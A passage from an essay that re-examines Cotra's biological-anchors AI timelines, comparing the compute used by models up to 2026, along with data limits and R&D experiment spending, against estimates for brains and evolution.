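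That revision, Cotra's *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), moved her median to about 2040, with a 15 per cent chance by 2030. She now thought that an AI able to automate AI research would be enough to transform the world, even if it couldn't yet do other sciences. She also expected such a system to need less training on long tasks, because programmers' code provides so much practice material. She had also underestimated, by a factor of nearly ten, how much computation a dollar bought in 2020.

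By 2026 she was revising her forecasts within weeks. In January she published her predictions for the year on the blog Planned Obsolescence, including a 10 per cent chance of nearly full automation of AI research. In February she wrote there, in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), that her January forecasts for software engineering already looked much too conservative.

Some critics had seen the weakness earlier. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, argued in 2022 that the model was overconfident because it used single values for the rates of progress instead of a range. The blogger Nostalgebraist thought the elaborate model depended on one or two inputs. He meant mainly Moore's law, and mentioned algorithmic progress only briefly.

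### What the anchors themselves look like now

Alexander found that the choice of anchors mattered surprisingly little. The highest and lowest anchors cancel out, and a model that keeps only a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days gives almost the same dates as the full set. He wasn't sure whether this meant the method worked or Cotra had been lucky.

He also argued that the shortest horizons, those of seconds, had been ruled out. METR, a group that tests AI systems, measures the tasks they can complete by how long those tasks take human experts. By early 2026 the best models could do tasks lasting hours, and he noted that they still weren't human-level AI.

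This mixes up two kinds of horizon. METR measures the length of the tasks a finished model can do, while Cotra's horizon is how long trainers must wait for feedback. Developers train language models mostly on predicting the next word, where the wait is about a second, yet the models learned to do tasks that take people hours. That favours the short-horizon anchor. Developers have since added training on longer tasks, which complicates the evidence, but they haven't needed to wait anything like years for feedback on each example.

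### How much computation real systems have used

GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP to train. Epoch AI estimates that the computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold every year since then. The largest training run it knows of, for Grok 4 from Elon Musk's AI company, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a forecast on the forum LessWrong, puts the largest models of 2026, probably including Anthropic's Mythos 5, at 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP.

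| System | Released | Training FLOP | Brain lifetimes (10^24 each) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 3 × 10^23 | 0.3 |
| PaLM | 2022 | 2.5 × 10^24 | 2.5 |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | Over 10^25 | Over 10 |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | 500 |
| Largest models of 2026 (forum estimate) | 2026 | 1.3 × 10^27 | 1,300 |

These numbers are rough. Companies often don't disclose how they trained a model, so Epoch AI sometimes has to estimate the computation used by comparing the model's test scores with those of models whose training it knows more about. In Epoch AI's *AI Models*, a database of more than 3,500 systems, the best estimates are accurate to within a factor of three and the most speculative to within a factor of 30. Estimates of the brain's computation are even less certain. Training Grok 4 took as much computation as a human brain performs in anywhere from 5 to 5,000 lifetimes, depending on whose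 estimate of the brain one uses.

By December 2026 the best models can often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI systems have solved famous open problems in mathematics. They are still unreliable as general employees. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* describes a November test of six models on real tasks from the institute's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the highest scores on Epoch's general index.

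In about 2022, developers began using more computation to train a system than a brain performs in a lifetime, but the result could not do everything a person can. People evidently learn more efficiently than these systems do, at least for the abilities the systems still lack. But training Grok 4 took less than 1,000 times the computation of a brain's lifetime, and only a 200-trillionth of evolution's. If human-level AI needed anything close to evolution's computation, it would be very surprising for AI to have come this far with so little.

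Cotra's anchors assume the algorithms of 2020, so a comparison with them also has to account for later improvements. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, a training run of 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP in 2026 would be equivalent to one of about 10^30 FLOP in 2020. That is 100 times her lifetime anchor and one hundredth of her short-horizon anchor.

Training compute almost certainly won't keep growing fivefold a year for the roughly 20 years it would take to get from Grok 4 to 10^41 FLOP, because much of the growth has come from spending more money and running computers for longer. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth since 2018 to longer training runs, a factor Cotra left out of her model, and expects growth to slow if runs stop getting longer after 2027.

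More computation doesn't always produce a proportionately better model. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, a very large model released in February 2025, disappointed many people. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI says he believes OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at programming than a smaller Anthropic model. Since late 2024, developers have also got better results by letting models reason for longer before answering, which moves some of the computation from training to use.

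### What it costs to run them

Companies don't publish the sizes of their leading models, so nobody outside can say how their running cost compares with a brain's. OpenAI did publish GPT-3's size, 175 billion parameters. At two operations per parameter for each token, and about five tokens for four words, a subjective second costs:

2 × 1.75 × 10^11 × 5 = about 2 × 10^12 FLOP

That is a fiftieth of Moravec's figure for a brain and a five-hundredth of 10^15. GPT-3 made up for its small size by training on about 300 billion tokens, which would take a person 1,900 years to read without a break at the same speed.

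Training takes about three times as much computation per token as running, because the computer must also work out how to adjust the parameters. GPT-3's training covered about 60 lifetimes of reading at a five-hundredth of a brain's speed. Multiplying by three for the extra work of training gives a total of about a third of a brain lifetime of computation. A large brain with little experience and a small network with a great deal can have similar totals, so matching the lifetime figure doesn't mean that a system learned the way a child does.

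### Whether pretraining replaces evolution or childhood

Pretraining is the long first stage of a language model's training, in which it learns to predict text. People disagree about what its biological counterpart is, and argued about this at length in the comments on Cotra's 2022 update.

Using Moravec's figure of 10^14 operations per second, one commenter estimated that a human brain performs about 10^23 operations in its first 30 years, about as many as GPT-3's training required. The commenter concluded that the brain was at least ten times more efficient, since GPT-3 could do perhaps a tenth of what a brain does, mainly the parts involving language.

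Another replied that brains aren't blank at birth, because evolution gives a child something like a pretrained network. On this view, a fair comparison would have to count the enormous amount of data and computation that went into evolution, which would make people look much less efficient.

The size of the genome limits how closely pretraining can be compared to evolution. Stored at two bytes per parameter, GPT-3 takes up 350 gigabytes, about 450 times as much as the human genome. Pretraining must therefore put far more information into the network than evolution could have put into a newborn, and much of it consists of facts and words that people learn during their lives. The genome could still contain the most valuable part, such as the brain's learning rules. Engineers supply a network's learning rules separately, when they design it. Pretraining seems to correspond to most of the learning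 done in childhood and an unknown share of what evolution contributed.

The two sides also disagreed about how much data a person gets. The first commenter estimated that people can outperform language models after learning from the equivalent of a few billion tokens, about a hundredth of what GPT-3 used. But the same commenter estimated that a person's senses take in a million bits per second, or 10^15 bits over 30 years. Someone asked how that made people efficient, since GPT-3 had seen less than a hundredth as much, only 6 × 10^12 bits even at 20 bits per token.

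The answer was that most of what people see and hear is repetitive, and that words carry much more useful information per bit. Children learn about the physical world before they learn language, which may make language easier to learn. Helen Keller lost her sight and hearing before she was two and still became a successful writer, which suggests that a person can do without most of the visual data. But she had touch and a teacher, so her case only limits how much sight and hearing can matter.

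Unlike evolution, AI developers can also draw on text that records the results of human thinking. The same commenter described the written record, about 10^12 bits, as a compressed summary of the 10^26 bits that everyone who ever lived took in through their senses. About 100 billion people have lived. If each brain had performed 10^24 operations, the thinking behind human culture would total 10^35 operations, a hundred million times more than the largest training runs. Many of those people died young, and most of their thinking was never written down, but a model that learns from a proof or a repair manual still gets the result without repeating the failed attempts.

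The best reply for someone who still holds the evolution-scale view is that developers may have needed only 10^27 operations because people, and evolution before them, had already done the rest. If so, the low figure is a poor guide to how much computation it would take to produce intelligence on a planet with no intelligent life. It is still the right figure for a builder on Earth, who can download text that people have written for almost nothing, and the symposium speakers of 2000 were asking about that builder.

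The supply of text may be a tighter limit than computation. One 2022 estimate put the text publicly available for training at about 3.2 trillion tokens, while Cotra's median model needed 22 trillion examples. Cotra had also assumed that data requirements grow more slowly than network size, as its 0.8th power. A 2022 study of a model called Chinchilla found that they should grow in direct proportion. For a network of 10 trillion parameters, 57 times the size of GPT-3, that means a 57-fold increase in data instead of a 25-fold one.

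A commenter on Cotra's update objected that this needn't push the date back. Chinchilla showed developers how to get better performance from the same computation, and a smaller network trained on more data might do as well as a large one. A brain can't make up for smaller size in this way, because getting twice as much experience would mean living twice as long. Brain size may therefore be a poor guide to the best size for an AI. However, according to the forum forecast of 2026, the largest models of 2028 will have less than a quarter of the data they could use.

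### The experiments behind the final run

The training figures count only the run that produced each released model. Before that, developers train models they never release and run many smaller experiments to find out which methods work. Much of this is search computation, in the terms of the older debate.

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated its size for three companies. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and only 9.6 per cent of it went on final runs. The share was 22.6 per cent at MiniMax and 12.3 per cent at Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese companies that published their accounts when they joined the stock market. Dividing a final run by its share gives the full cost:

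5 × 10^26 ÷ 0.226 = 2 × 10^27

5 × 10^26 ÷ 0.096 = 5 × 10^27

For a run the size of Grok 4, the search would therefore multiply the total by four to ten. The multiple is probably lower in operations, because Denain and Wu measured dollars and experiments tend to leave chips idle more of the time.

A company that follows the leaders should need fewer experiments, because it can read their papers or train on their models' answers. MiniMax's higher share of spending on final runs fits this, but Z.ai's share doesn't, and three companies are too few to settle the question. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* notes that even these followers spend much more on experiments than on final runs.

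The chips that companies use provide another estimate of the search. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI had computing power equal to about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025, and used roughly half of its computing that year for research and training. An H100 peaks at about 10^15 FLOP/s, and large training runs typically achieve 15 to 35 per cent of that. At that rate, half of OpenAI's chips would perform between 4 × 10^27 and 10^28 FLOP in a year. The five largest American developers together had about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. If they all devoted half to research and training, the total would be 1.4 × 10^28 to 3.4 × 10^28 FLOP a year.

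Earlier years add little to this, because computing has grown so quickly. The amount OpenAI used quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025. If it had always grown at that rate, all the previous years together would add only a third to the latest year's total.

The search also used the researchers' brains. If 100,000 people had each worked on AI for ten years, at 2,000 hours a year, and their brains each ran at 10^15 operations per second, they would have performed about 7 × 10^27 operations, comparable with a year of OpenAI's research computing. All of this adds up to less than 10^29 operations, about a trillionth of Cotra's estimate for evolution.
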